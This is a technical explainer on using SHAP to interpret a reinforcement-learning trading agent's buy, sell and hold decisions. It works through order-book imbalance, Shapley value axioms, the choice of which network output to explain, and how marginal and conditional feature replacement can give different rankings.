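# Explaining a trading policy's buy and sell decisions with SHAP, and what global feature importance leaves out

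## The trading policy, its order-side decision and the Shapley value

A reinforcement-learning trading agent is a program that learns by trial and error when to buy an asset, when to sell it and when to place no order. It makes these decisions with a neural network, and a reader can't tell from the network's weights why the agent bought at 10:31 and not at 10:30. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that provides a limited explanation by dividing one model output among the input features and giving each feature a number for its share. Practitioners average the absolute values of these numbers over many recorded decisions to rank the features, and call the result global feature importance.

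Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024) produced such a ranking for a simulated trader in *Transparency as Delayed Observability in Multi-Agent Systems*. They wanted to know which market data mattered most when the trader chose between buying, selling and holding, and how the ranking changed when information about recent trades arrived late.

A ranking like theirs is easy to produce and to over-interpret. It shows the size of each feature's influence, but not its direction or how features combine, which make up most of a trading rule. For example, an agent might buy if the waiting buyers outweigh the waiting sellers and the last trades went the same way, unless it already holds too much stock. How much of such a rule a reader can recover depends on what the agent could observe and how the analyst built the ranking.

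### The limit order book

More than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book, according to *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (Gould and Bonart, 2015). The book is the exchange's list of unfilled orders for one asset. A buyer states a quantity and the highest price they will pay. If the book already has a sell order at or below that price, the exchange matches the two immediately, and the incoming order counts as a market order. Otherwise, the buy order stays in the book as a limit order until a seller accepts its price or the buyer cancels it.

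The best bid is the highest price among the waiting buy orders, and the best ask is the lowest price among the waiting sell orders. Their average is the mid-price, usually treated as the current price, and their difference is the spread. Dwarakanath and colleagues give an example with a mid-price of 10000.5 cents and a spread of 1 cent, which puts the best bid at 10000 and the best ask at 10001. A trader who buys immediately pays the ask and, on selling straight away, receives the bid, so they lose the spread.

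Imbalance compares the quantities on the two sides. Gould and Bonart calculate it as the volume waiting at the best bid minus the volume at the best ask, divided by the sum of the two. With 300 shares at the bid and 100 at the ask, the imbalance is 200/400, or 0.5. The measure runs from −1, when nearly all the volume is sell orders, to +1, when nearly all of it is buy orders. A value of 0 means the two sides are equal.

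There is decent evidence that a trading agent should take imbalance into account. Gould and Bonart fitted a simple statistical model to data from all of 2014 for ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, using imbalance alone to predict the direction of the next mid-price move. On held-out data, the model improved on a no-information baseline by about 50 to 60 per cent for stocks below 50 dollars, and by about 10 to 30 per cent for stocks above 100 dollars. However, it predicts only the next move. If an agent acts once a minute, the price may move many times between decisions, so the result does not settle how useful imbalance is to it.

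The name "imbalance" also covers different quantities, which readers of an importance chart should keep apart. Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues (2021), in *ABIDES-Gym*, divide the bid volume by the total volume over the first three price levels, so their imbalance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 for a balanced book. Chakrabarty and Pal (2026), in *DeepSeekMath Meets Order Book*, use order-flow imbalance, which tracks changes in the queues. If the best bid price stays the same, the bid flow is the change in volume at that price. If the best bid rises, the whole new queue counts as an inflow, and if it falls, the whole old queue counts as an outflow. The ask flow follows the same rules with rises and falls swapped, and the imbalance is bid flow minus ask flow. Order-flow imbalance can therefore be negative even when the bid queue is long, because the queue may be shrinking.

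### One decision step

The trader that Dwarakanath and colleagues studied acts once a minute from 9:30 in the morning to 4 in the afternoon, which makes 390 decisions a day. At each one it receives an observation, a list of feature values. The list includes

- the prices and volumes of quoted orders over a recent window
- the spread, and the depth (half the distance between the worst sell price and the worst buy price in the book)
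- its own inventory of stock and its own cash
- momentum, the current mid-price divided by the mid-price 1, 10 and 30 steps earlier
- the prices and volumes of recent trades, which may arrive late.

A policy's observation can contain much less information than the state of the market. In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026), the simulator tracks price, inventory, cash and the rates at which orders arrive, but the trading policy receives only its inventory and the time, over the latest 40 steps. No attribution method could give price its own bar in a feature importance chart for that policy, however much price affects its profits.

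In Chakrabarty and Pal's agents, one network turns ten order-flow imbalances into six return forecasts over different horizons, and the policy receives those forecasts and its own previous action. A SHAP analysis of the policy would therefore rank the forecasts. To rank the order-book features, the analyst would have to treat the forecaster and the policy as a single model.

The policy network takes the observation and computes a raw score for each available action, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

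P(buy) = e^z(buy) / ( e^z(buy) + e^z(sell) + e^z(hold) )

where z(buy) is the buy logit, and so on. Suppose the logits are 2 for buy, 0 for sell and 1 for hold. The three powers are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and the probabilities come to about 67, 9 and 24 per cent. The buy-sell margin, which is the buy logit minus the sell logit, is 2 here, and buying is e² or about 7.4 times as likely as selling. The agent then draws its order side at random with these probabilities. The same observation can therefore lead to a buy on one occasion and to a hold on another, and during training this randomness is how the agent tries out alternatives.

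In this case, the trader chooses both an order side and a half-spread, which is the distance from the mid-price at which it places its order. If the mid-price is 10000.5 cents, a buy order with a half-spread of 2.5 cents goes into the book at 9998 cents and may never trade. An explanation of the order side doesn't explain the choice of half-spread.

After each action, the agent receives a reward, which Dwarakanath and colleagues define as the change in the portfolio's value (cash plus inventory times mid-price) from one step to the next. An agent that holds 100 shares while the mid-price rises by 2 cents earns a reward of 2 dollars. An agent that buys 100 shares at the ask of 10001 cents while the mid-price stays at 10000.5 gets a reward of minus 50 cents, because it paid half a cent per share more than the mid-price. The rewards over a day add up to the day's profit. Training discounts later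 rewards by a factor of 0.9999 per step, so a reward in the last minute still counts for about 96 per cent of an equal reward in the first.

Dwarakanath and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of decisions, then adjusts the network to make the actions that turned out better than expected more probable. It removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction (say, 20 per cent) in one update. PPO was still used in trading research in 2026, both in *Robust Market Making* and by Chakrabarty and Pal.

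The market was a simulation in ABIDES (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019), in which trading programs send timestamped messages to an exchange program. The exchange matches orders by best price and then by age. Amrouni and colleagues added a way to pause the simulation whenever the learning agent is due to act, and *ABIDES-MARL* (2025) extends the simulator to several learners that must all observe the same market before they act. Dwarakanath and colleagues ran a version with 24 rule-following background traders and two learners, and did not calibrate it to any real market.

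This loop doesn't necessarily produce a good trader. Chakrabarty and Pal's PPO agents had negative average returns on all three stocks they tried, though the sample was very small (one hour of one day in 2013). SHAP applies the same way to a losing policy as to a profitable one, because it uses the network's output rather than the profit.

### Shapley's rule for dividing a payoff

SHAP's arithmetic comes from cooperative game theory, where several players produce a payoff together and someone has to decide how much of it each deserves. Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953, in a paper that Cambridge put online as *A value for n-person games* (2009). The paper starts from the need to value the prospect of having to play a game. Shapley (1967) describes the value more plainly in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition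 formed at random".

To make that exact, let F be the set of all players and let v(C) be the payoff that a coalition C, any subset of the players, obtains on its own. The Shapley value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |C|! × (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition C that leaves i out, |C| is the number of players in C, and the exclamation mark is the factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The second bracket is what i adds by joining C. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the members of C stand ahead of i when all the players queue up in random order. So there is an easier way to do the sum by hand: list every order in which the players could arrive, note what i adds on arrival in each, and take the average.

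Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a majority. No party wins alone and any two win together, so whichever party joins second turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party joins second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, which reflects their equal power despite their unequal seat counts.

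Four conditions, or axioms, single this rule out from all other ways of dividing the payoff:

- Efficiency. The players' values add up to v(F) − v(∅), the payoff of the full coalition minus the payoff with no players at all.
- Linearity. If the payoff is a weighted sum of two other payoffs, each player's value is the same weighted sum of its values in the two separate games.
- Symmetry. Two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal values.
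- Nullity. A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

Nullity does not follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Splitting the payoff into equal parts satisfies those three axioms but still rewards a player who contributes nothing. Nullity excludes the equal split and ensures that a feature that adds nothing in any coalition has no bar in the trading policy's chart.

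### From players to features

SHAP treats the features of one observation as the players and one output of the model as the payoff. The full coalition is the observation as it stood, and v(F) is the output the network actually gave, for instance the buy-sell margin at 10:31. The empty coalition is a model that knows nothing about the observation, and v(∅) is the average output, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. In between, v(C) is the average output when only the features in C are known. Efficiency then becomes an accounting identity:

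output at this observation = average output + sum of the SHAP values

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They derive the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions.

A trained network needs a value for every input, so the analyst has to fill in the unknown features with recorded values. These can be drawn from all cases or only from cases that match the known features. The two methods are equivalent when the features are independent, so the following example uses independent features.

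Suppose a trader uses two features, each reduced to its sign. Let b be +1 when the bid queue is longer than the ask queue and −1 when it is shorter. Let t be +1 when recent trades came mostly from buyers and −1 when they came mostly from sellers. The trader's buy-sell margin is 4 when both features are +1, so it buys. In every other case the margin is 0, and the trader is indifferent between buying and selling. Each feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of the other, so each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time.

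Now suppose both signs are positive, and work out the four coalition values:

- With nothing known, the average margin is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.
- With only b known to be +1, t may go either way, and the average is (4 + 0)/2 = 2.
- With only t known to be +1, the average is also 2.
- With both known, the margin is 4.

If b comes first, it raises the average from 1 to 2, a contribution of 1, and t then raises it from 2 to 4, a contribution of 2. If t comes first, t contributes 1 and b contributes 2. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The two values sum to 3, which is the actual margin of 4 minus the average of 1.

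The same steps at the other three observations fill in the table.

| b | t | Buy-sell margin | SHAP value of b | SHAP value of t | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the second row, b has a positive SHAP value even though the margin is 0. SHAP measures against the average margin of 1, and a long bid queue raises the expected margin when trade flow is unknown. Once t is known to be −1, b makes no difference. The SHAP value of 0.5 is the average of these two effects. In the first row, b = +1 has a SHAP value of 1.5, although the policy and the value of b are the same.

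A third feature, q, is the sign of the trader's inventory: +1 when it owns stock and −1 when it has sold stock it does not own. Let q also be independent of the other features and equally likely to take either sign. If the trader ignores inventory, q adds nothing to any coalition, so nullity gives it zero, and b and t keep their 1.5 each. If the trader instead tends to trade back toward zero inventory, so that the new margin is the old margin minus q, linearity means the two parts can be worked out separately. At an observation where all three features are +1, b and t still get 1.5 each and q gets −1. These values sum to 2, which is the new margin of 3 minus the average, which is still 1.

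The payoff can be a probability instead of a margin, as in the game Beechey and colleagues use to explain an agent's behaviour. In one example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where a sign gives a direction and a distance. The car always turns right if it can read either item, and picks a side at random if it can read neither. The value for turning right is therefore 0.5 with neither item and 1 with either or both. Whichever item is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.25 on average over the two orders. The signals b and t also got equal shares when both were positive, although the trader needs both to produce the high margin, so equal shares don't show whether one input would be enough.

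### One decision and many

Each row of the table explains one decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and reports a common division between local explanations, which account for one choice of action, and global explanations, which describe the whole policy. SHAP is a local method. Lundberg and Lee present it as a way to explain a model's output at a single input, and all four axioms apply to the game defined at that input.

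Researchers compute global feature importance by combining many local explanations. Dwarakanath and colleagues used the usual method, averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset of recorded observations and actions. For the two-feature trader, whose four observations are equally common, this gives 1 for b and 1 for t, reducing the table's eight SHAP values to two.

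## Choosing which output of the policy to explain

SHAP divides up one number, but an order-side decision involves several: three logits, three probabilities, and the numeric code for the chosen action. PPO usually also trains a second network to estimate total future reward. An analyst can run SHAP on any of these outputs, and the resulting charts may rank features differently.

The table uses the earlier example, with logits of 2 for buy, 0 for sell and 1 for hold.

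| Explained output | Value in the example | Question its SHAP values answer |
|---|---|---|
| Buy logit | 2 | What raised or lowered the buy score, whatever happened to the other scores? |
| Buy probability | 0.67 | What made a buy order more or less likely? |
| Buy-sell margin | 2 | What favoured buying over selling? |
| Action code (sell −1, hold 0, buy 1) | −1, 0 or 1, with an average of 0.58 | What moved the average code? |
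| Value estimate | An amount of money, from the second network | What made the expected future reward higher or lower? |

### A shift shared by all the logits

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to each of the logits 2, 0 and 1 makes them 3, 1 and 2 but leaves the probabilities at 67, 9 and 24 per cent. The buy logit has still risen by 1, and SHAP attributes that increase to some feature.

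This can badly distort a ranking. The two-feature trader's margin is 4 when b (the queue signal) and t (the trade signal) are both positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose its sell and hold logits are always 0, so that the buy logit equals the margin and each signal has a global importance of 1. Suppose we then add a third feature, volatility, which is high half the time, independently of the other two. High volatility adds 1 to all three logits, and low volatility subtracts 1. When we explain the buy logit, volatility gets a SHAP value of +1 or −1 at every observation, so its global importance is also 1. The chart has three equal bars, although volatility never changes the probability of any order. When we explain the margin instead, volatility's global importance is 0.

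Training doesn't remove a shift like this. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged but can arbitrarily change each logit's gradients (how fast the logit changes with each input). The same applies to PPO, whose policy update uses only the probabilities. Separate training runs can produce equivalent models with very different logits, according to *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). The logit charts of two equivalent policies may therefore differ.

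Most of this work concerns gradients and image classifiers, but the problem is not specific to them. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) modifies a classifier so that its logits depend strongly on one corner of an internal layer, without altering any probability. The paper extends the concern to methods that, like SHAP, compare outputs at different inputs.

The remedy is to explain the margin, which is the buy logit minus the sell logit. Setpal and Liu (2026) prove a version of this for image classifiers in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. Adding the same arbitrary map to every class's attribution map doesn't change the predicted probabilities, and subtracting one class's map from another's cancels the addition. SHAP's linearity axiom implies that a feature's SHAP value for the margin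 is its value for the buy logit minus its value for the sell logit, so any contribution common to both logits cancels.

The sell logit's SHAP values have to be subtracted from the buy logit's before taking absolute values. If a feature's SHAP values are +1 for the buy logit and −1 for the sell logit, its SHAP value for the margin is 2, but subtracting the absolute values gives 0.

### Probabilities and confident decisions

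Explaining a probability also gets rid of the shared shift, but it makes the size of each SHAP value depend on how confident the policy already is. With only buying and selling available, the probability of buying is

P(buy) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−margin) )

Raising the margin from 0 to 2 lifts this probability from 0.50 to 0.88. The same two-unit increase from 4 to 6 lifts it only from 0.982 to 0.998, a change about 25 times smaller.

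Explaining the probability instead of the margin can reverse the ranking of two features. Suppose feature A moves the margin between 4 and 6 in confident decisions, and feature B moves it between −0.5 and 0.5 in close ones. A's effect on the margin is twice the size of B's, but B's effect on the probability is about 16 times the size of A's.

Both rankings are valid. Over 1,000 decisions, raising the margin from 0 to 2 turns about 381 sells into buys, and raising it from 4 to 6 turns about 16. An analyst who wants to know what changes the agent's orders should explain the probability. The margin better shows what the network responds to, including in decisions that are not close. However, a few extreme decisions can dominate a margin chart. For example, a feature that raises the margin from 10 to 20 gets a large SHAP value but changes fewer than one order in 20,000.

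### Why three actions need two contrasts

A feature can also change the buy and sell probabilities by changing only the hold logit. Suppose the logits for buying, selling and holding are again 2, 0 and 1, and a narrow spread lowers the hold logit to −1. The probabilities become about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The narrow spread has made the agent more willing to trade, so both buying and selling are more likely. It therefore looks like a reason to buy on a chart of the buy probability and a reason to sell on a chart of the sell probability. A chart of the margin doesn't show the effect, because the margin is still 2.

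Three probabilities that sum to 1 can vary in two independent ways, so no single number captures them. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, use two contrasts for a three-class prediction. Leaving out their scaling factors, and with the trader's actions as the classes, these are

buy against sell = z(buy) − z(sell)

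trade against hold = [ z(buy) + z(sell) ] / 2 − z(hold)

The narrow spread raises the second contrast from 0 to 2 and does not change the first. A shared shift cancels in both. Together, the two contrasts determine all three probabilities, and an analyst can run ordinary SHAP on each contrast.

With the scaling factors put back, a feature's two SHAP values form an arrow whose length measures its total effect. Noé and colleagues illustrate this with a model that identifies three species of iris from four measurements. For one flower, petal length had the second-longest arrow (1.02, against 1.27 for petal width) but almost no effect in the direction of the species virginica (0.01), because it moved probability between the other two species. Similarly, a trading feature could strongly influence whether the agent buys or sells but barely affect whether it trades at all.

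The trade-against-hold contrast differs from the probability of trading. With buy, sell and hold logits of 2, 0 and 1, the contrast is 0, although the agent trades about 76 per cent of the time. If the buy logit rises to 3 and the sell logit falls to −1, the contrast stays at 0 while the probability of trading rises to 88 per cent. An analyst who cares about trading frequency should explain one minus the hold probability. Features that only make the agent favour buying over selling, or the reverse, will then get some credit too.

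### Averaging action codes

Programs store actions as numbers, so SHAP can explain the stored number directly. *ReShap* (2026), a method for explaining reinforcement-learning agents, uses the action itself when the policy always gives the same action for the same observation, and the action's probability when the policy draws actions at random. Using the action itself makes sense when it is a quantity, such as the half-spread, because the average of 2 and 3 cents is 2.5 cents, a distance the agent could choose.

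Explaining the average action code doesn't work as well for an order side. With codes of −1 for sell, 0 for hold and 1 for buy, an even mix of buying and selling has an average code of 0, the same as always holding. Suppose the arrival of news switches the policy from always holding to buying and selling with equal probability, and no other feature matters. The average code is 0 in every coalition, so news gets a SHAP value of zero despite being the only feature that affects the agent's behaviour. If the actions are instead coded as 0 for hold, 1 for buy and 2 for sell, news moves the average code from 0 to 1.5 and becomes the only feature with a nonzero SHAP value, even though the policy hasn't changed.

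Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, reject this kind of explanation because "it is not meaningful to sum discrete actions". That objection is a little too strong for the codes −1, 0 and 1, whose average equals the buy probability minus the sell probability. This is the agent's average net direction, which is reasonable to explain if all orders are the same size. But it doesn't distinguish holding from buying and selling with equal probability. The analyst should also calculate it from the probabilities rather than from sampled actions, because no feature accounts for the randomness of sampling.

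### Q-values and the market maker's chart

Trading agents that use deep Q-learning have a network that estimates a Q-value for each action instead of a policy network. An action's Q-value is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now. After training, the agent normally picks the action with the highest Q-value.

Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an agent in the ABIDES simulator as a market maker, a trader that offers both to buy and to sell. The network received 10 features and produced 605 Q-values, one for each combination of 11 buy-price settings, 11 sell-price settings and 5 fractions of the inventory to offload. The SHAP chart has one bar per feature, whose length shows the feature's importance, with a differently coloured segment for each action. The latest change in the mid-price ranks first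 and the current spread second. Current inventory, previous inventory and the previous spread have minimal effect.

The bars measure each feature's impact on predicted returns, although Fernández Vicente interprets them as showing its impact on action selection. Suppose the agent owns stock and a price rise adds 10 dollars to all 605 Q-values. The price change then receives credit for every action, even though the action with the highest Q-value stays the same. The reward in this study includes gains and losses on inventory, so part of the mid-price bar could come from this effect, but the chart doesn't show how much. Its colours also don't separate buying from selling, because every action sets a price for both.

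If all the Q-values rise by the same amount, the agent expects to do better whatever it does, whereas the same shift in a policy network's logits has no meaning. But the rise in Q-values doesn't explain why the agent chose one action over another. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found the same problem in chess. Removing White's queen from one position lowers the Q-values of all moves about equally, so methods that track raw changes in value mark the queen as important, even though it plays no part in the tactic behind the chosen move.

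They then gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players. The players solved 57 per cent of the puzzles without highlighting, 25 per cent with highlights based only on the chosen move's Q-value, and 72 per cent with the new method. The paper's text describes the single-Q-value highlights as marginally better than none, which contradicts its own figures. The new method compares the chosen move with the alternatives, but it also gives lower scores to pieces that mainly affect other moves. The experiment therefore supports explaining a choice relative to its alternatives, but it doesn't show how much that comparison contributed to the improvement.

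Puri and colleagues compare actions by applying softmax to their Q-values. For a trading agent, the resulting probabilities depend on the currency unit. If buying is worth 2 cents more than selling, softmax gives buying a probability of 88 per cent when the Q-values are in cents and 50.5 per cent when they are in dollars. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value would buy in both cases, so neither percentage is its actual probability of buying.

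Explaining the difference between two Q-values avoids merging selling and holding. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, calculate Shapley values for the Q-value of the best action minus the Q-value of an alternative. For a trader, this shows which features made buying look more profitable than selling, and by how much money. They also propose averaging the difference over all possible actions, but if the actions are buying, selling and holding, that would merge selling and holding again.

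### Behaviour and predicted return

The value estimate is even further from the decision, because it doesn't compare actions. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates feature attributions from a value estimate. This is a sensible way to find which features make an agent's prospects look good or bad, but it can't explain why the agent bought.

Beechey and colleagues demonstrate this with a small grid in which the best move is north from every square. The predicted return for moving north is 8 from the two squares in the bottom row and 9 from the two squares above, so the average is 8.5. At a bottom square, learning the row lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8, whether or not the column is already known. The row therefore gets a SHAP value of −0.5, although the agent would move north from any row. The same could happen with a trading policy that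 always buys. If its expected profit is higher with a whole day left than with ten minutes left, the time of day will affect its value estimate but not its order side.

Explaining the value estimate can also hide features that determine the action. In a noughts-and-crosses position from the same paper, the agent must block its opponent's line or lose. Every game between these two players ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and no square gets any credit, including the two that forced the move.

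In their later paper, Beechey and colleagues explicitly separate explaining behaviour (the probability of an action) from explaining prediction (an estimate of return). At the junction described earlier, the sign's direction and distance each contribute +0.25 to the probability of turning right, but −0.25 to the predicted return because this junction is further from the destination than the next one. They contribute nothing to the return the car actually obtains, a third quantity that could be explained, because both routes are equally long.

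In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning on Financial Stock Trading using SHAP*, Kumar, Vishal and Ravi (2022) explain the reward that a deep Q-learning agent predicts from the previous 30 days, but they read the red and blue bars in their charts as buy and sell actions. In SHAP's standard waterfall plot, red marks contributions that raise the output and blue marks those that lower it, so here the colours show what raised or lowered the predicted reward. SHAP also explains a prediction whether or not it is accurate. For Bajaj Finance, the network predicted a reward of about −2,822 for a purchase that made a profit.

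### A rule for choosing

The buy-sell margin is the output to use for explaining why the policy chose to buy rather than sell, or the reverse. If the agent can also hold, the explanation needs a second contrast between trading and holding. Probabilities are suited to questions about how often the orders would change. For a deep Q-learning agent, the outputs to explain are differences between Q-values, and the value estimate is best kept for questions about expected reward.

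Anyone who publishes the chart should give the formula for the explained output, its units, and which sign means buying. If a bar combines SHAP values for several actions, they should also state how they combined the values and whether they took absolute values before or after doing so.

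## Deciding what it means for a feature to be absent

Shapley's formula requires an output for every subset of the features, but a trained policy can't run on a partial observation. The analyst has to choose a rule for filling in the missing values, and two reasonable rules can produce different feature rankings for the same policy and the same recorded decisions.

Most methods fill in absent features with recorded values, known as background data. The analyst could instead train a new policy for each subset of features, but Beechey and colleagues point out that training may fail when the agent sees only part of the state, and that the new policy may act quite differently from the one the analyst wants to explain. Using a placeholder such as −999 also works poorly, because the network never learned that −999 means "unknown".

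### An ignored input that gets a bar

Let x be the observation to explain, C the set of known features and R the remaining ones. Let f be the explained output, and let E stand for an average over the background data. Marginal replacement takes the missing values from any background row:

v(C) = E[ f(x_C, X_R) ]

Conditional replacement takes them only from rows in which the known features have the same values as in x:

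v(C) = E[ f(x_C, X_R) | X_C = x_C ]

Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two rules agree only when features are independent. The earlier two-feature trader had independent features, but market features are rarely independent. For example, a long bid queue tends to go with recent buying.

Suppose a trader's buy-sell margin is 3b, where b is again the sign of the queue imbalance. The trader also receives t, the sign of recent trade flow, but its network does not use t. Each sign is positive half the time, and the two agree in 90 per cent of the recorded decisions, so their correlation is 0.8.

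Under marginal replacement, knowing t doesn't change the average margin, because b still comes from all the rows and averages 0. Under conditional replacement, b comes only from rows with the same t. It equals t in 90 per cent of them and −t in the other 10 per cent, so the average margin is 3 × (0.9t − 0.1t) = 2.4t.

| Known features | Average margin, marginal | Average margin, conditional |
|---|---|---|
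| None | 0 | 0 |
| b | 3b | 3b |
| t | 0 | 2.4t |
| b and t | 3b | 3b |

Marginal replacement gives b a SHAP value of 3b and t a value of 0, so their global importances are 3 and 0. For conditional replacement, averaging over the two orders of arrival gives

SHAP value of t = ½ [ (2.4t − 0) + (3b − 3b) ] = 1.2t

SHAP value of b = ½ [ (3b − 0) + (3b − 2.4t) ] = 3b − 1.2t

The value for t always has size 1.2. The value for b has size 1.8 when the signs agree and 4.2 when they disagree, so its average size is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 4.2 = 2.04. The bar for t, which the network ignores, is now more than half as long as the bar for b, the only input the network uses.

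This doesn't violate the nullity axiom, because the axiom applies to the game and not to the network. In the conditional game, t changes the value when it is added first, because it carries information about b. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show the same thing with two binary features that always match and a model that returns the first. Conditional replacement gives the second feature a value of +¼ or −¼, and marginal replacement gives it zero.

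The more strongly the two inputs are correlated, the less a conditional chart distinguishes them. If b and t always agreed, each would have a global importance of 1.5. If the observation contained a third feature that also always agreed with them, each of the three would have an importance of 1. The chart for an agent that observes momentum over 1, 10 and 30 steps may therefore show three modest momentum bars instead of the one long bar it would show if the agent had a single momentum feature.

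A conditional chart can give credit to a feature that the model never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then added body mass index to the explanation. Body mass index received credit because it correlates with the model's inputs, and the importance of the other features fell. The paper suggests using this effect to check whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out.

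But the same property can hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman. In their data, every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, conditional replacement gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting well, although the model ignores lifting. Marginal replacement gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting.

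### Order books that cannot exist

Marginal replacement has a different weakness, which is that it can give the network combinations of values that could not occur in the market. Suppose that at the explained decision the best bid is 10000 cents, the best ask is 10001 and the spread is 1. A background row has a bid of 10003, an ask of 10006 and a spread of 3. If the ask and the spread are known but the bid is filled in from the background row, the network receives a bid of 10003, an ask of 10001 and a spread of 1. No exchange would show this book, because the exchange would already have matched the two orders. The spread is also wrong, since the ask minus the bid is −2.

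The network still produces its three logits, but its training data included no book like this, so the logits depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. SHAP averages them in with the rest. The resulting errors can go in either direction, and can even give a bar of zero to a feature that the policy uses. A window of past prices has the same problem. If one minute's price comes from another day, the window shows the price jumping by hundreds of cents and then jumping back.

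Marginal replacement as defined above takes all the missing values from the same row, so they are consistent with one another. A variant draws each missing feature separately, so even the missing values may be inconsistent with one another. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), this produces more impossible inputs, yet the analysts in its study rated the variant's explanations the clearest. That is a reason not to treat readers' approval as evidence that an attribution is right.

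*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) offers a compromise for features with an exact relationship, filling in missing values freely except where this would break a known constraint. The paper's example is a loan applicant aged 35, whose data also include a life stage that depends entirely on age. Ordinary marginal replacement sometimes combines age 35 with the life stage "older", and it gives life stage an attribution of +0.2299, the largest of any feature. With the constraint enforced, life stage's attribution drops to exactly zero and age ranks first. For an order book, the constraint would be that the spread equals the ask minus the bid.

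But enforcing constraints can again give credit to inputs that the policy ignores. Suppose a policy uses only the spread, and neither the bid nor the ask alone gives any information about it. Together, they determine the spread. The spread therefore gets the credit unless both quotes are added before it, which happens in a third of the orderings, so it ends up with two thirds of the total and the bid and ask get a sixth each. It's simpler to treat the bid, ask and spread as one player and replace them together. The three values then always match each other, although they may still not match the rest of the observation, and the chart has one bar for all three.

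### Conditioning on the states the policy visits

Beechey and colleagues favour conditional replacement for reinforcement learning, with one important detail: the background consists of the states that the policy itself visits. To explain the probability of an action a in state s, they use what they call a characteristic function, which is the payoff v(C) of each coalition:

v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) × π(s′, a)

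The sum runs over all non-terminal states s′. π(s′, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in s′, and p(s′ | s_C) is how often the policy is in s′ when the known features have the same values as in s. For the trader, v(C) might be how often it buys, on average, across the situations it encounters where the known features have those values. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other function of the known features predicts the policy's action probabilities with a smaller mean squared error.

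Their self-driving car example shows how this works. On each trip, the car turns right at a sign showing a right arrow and 10 miles, then left at a sign showing a left arrow and 2 miles. Half of its decisions are right turns, and the arrow or the distance alone is enough to identify the first sign. In the earlier example, the probability of a right turn is therefore 0.5 when neither feature is known and 1 when at least one is, which gives direction and distance SHAP values of 0.25 each.

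These values don't depend on which item the car's network reads. Here are three networks that would drive the same route, with the SHAP values for turning right at the first sign.

| What the network does | Marginal: direction, distance | Conditional: direction, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the arrow | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Turns right at 10 miles and left at 2 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Turns right if the arrow points right or the distance is 10 miles | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

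The two camps disagree about whether these networks should get the same explanation. The networks behave identically in every state they visit, so an explanation of behaviour arguably should not distinguish them. But if the city put up a sign showing a right arrow and 2 miles, the first and third networks would turn right and the second would turn left. Only the marginal values reflect this difference, because computing them involves running the networks on signs that don't exist yet.

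Beechey and colleagues give two arguments for conditioning. First, they argue that a change in a policy's output means little if the policy was not defined for that state. This is convincing for a bid above the ask, but less so for combinations of feature values that are merely rare. Second, they argue that trained networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree, so guaranteeing that unused inputs get zero attribution matters only in contrived examples.

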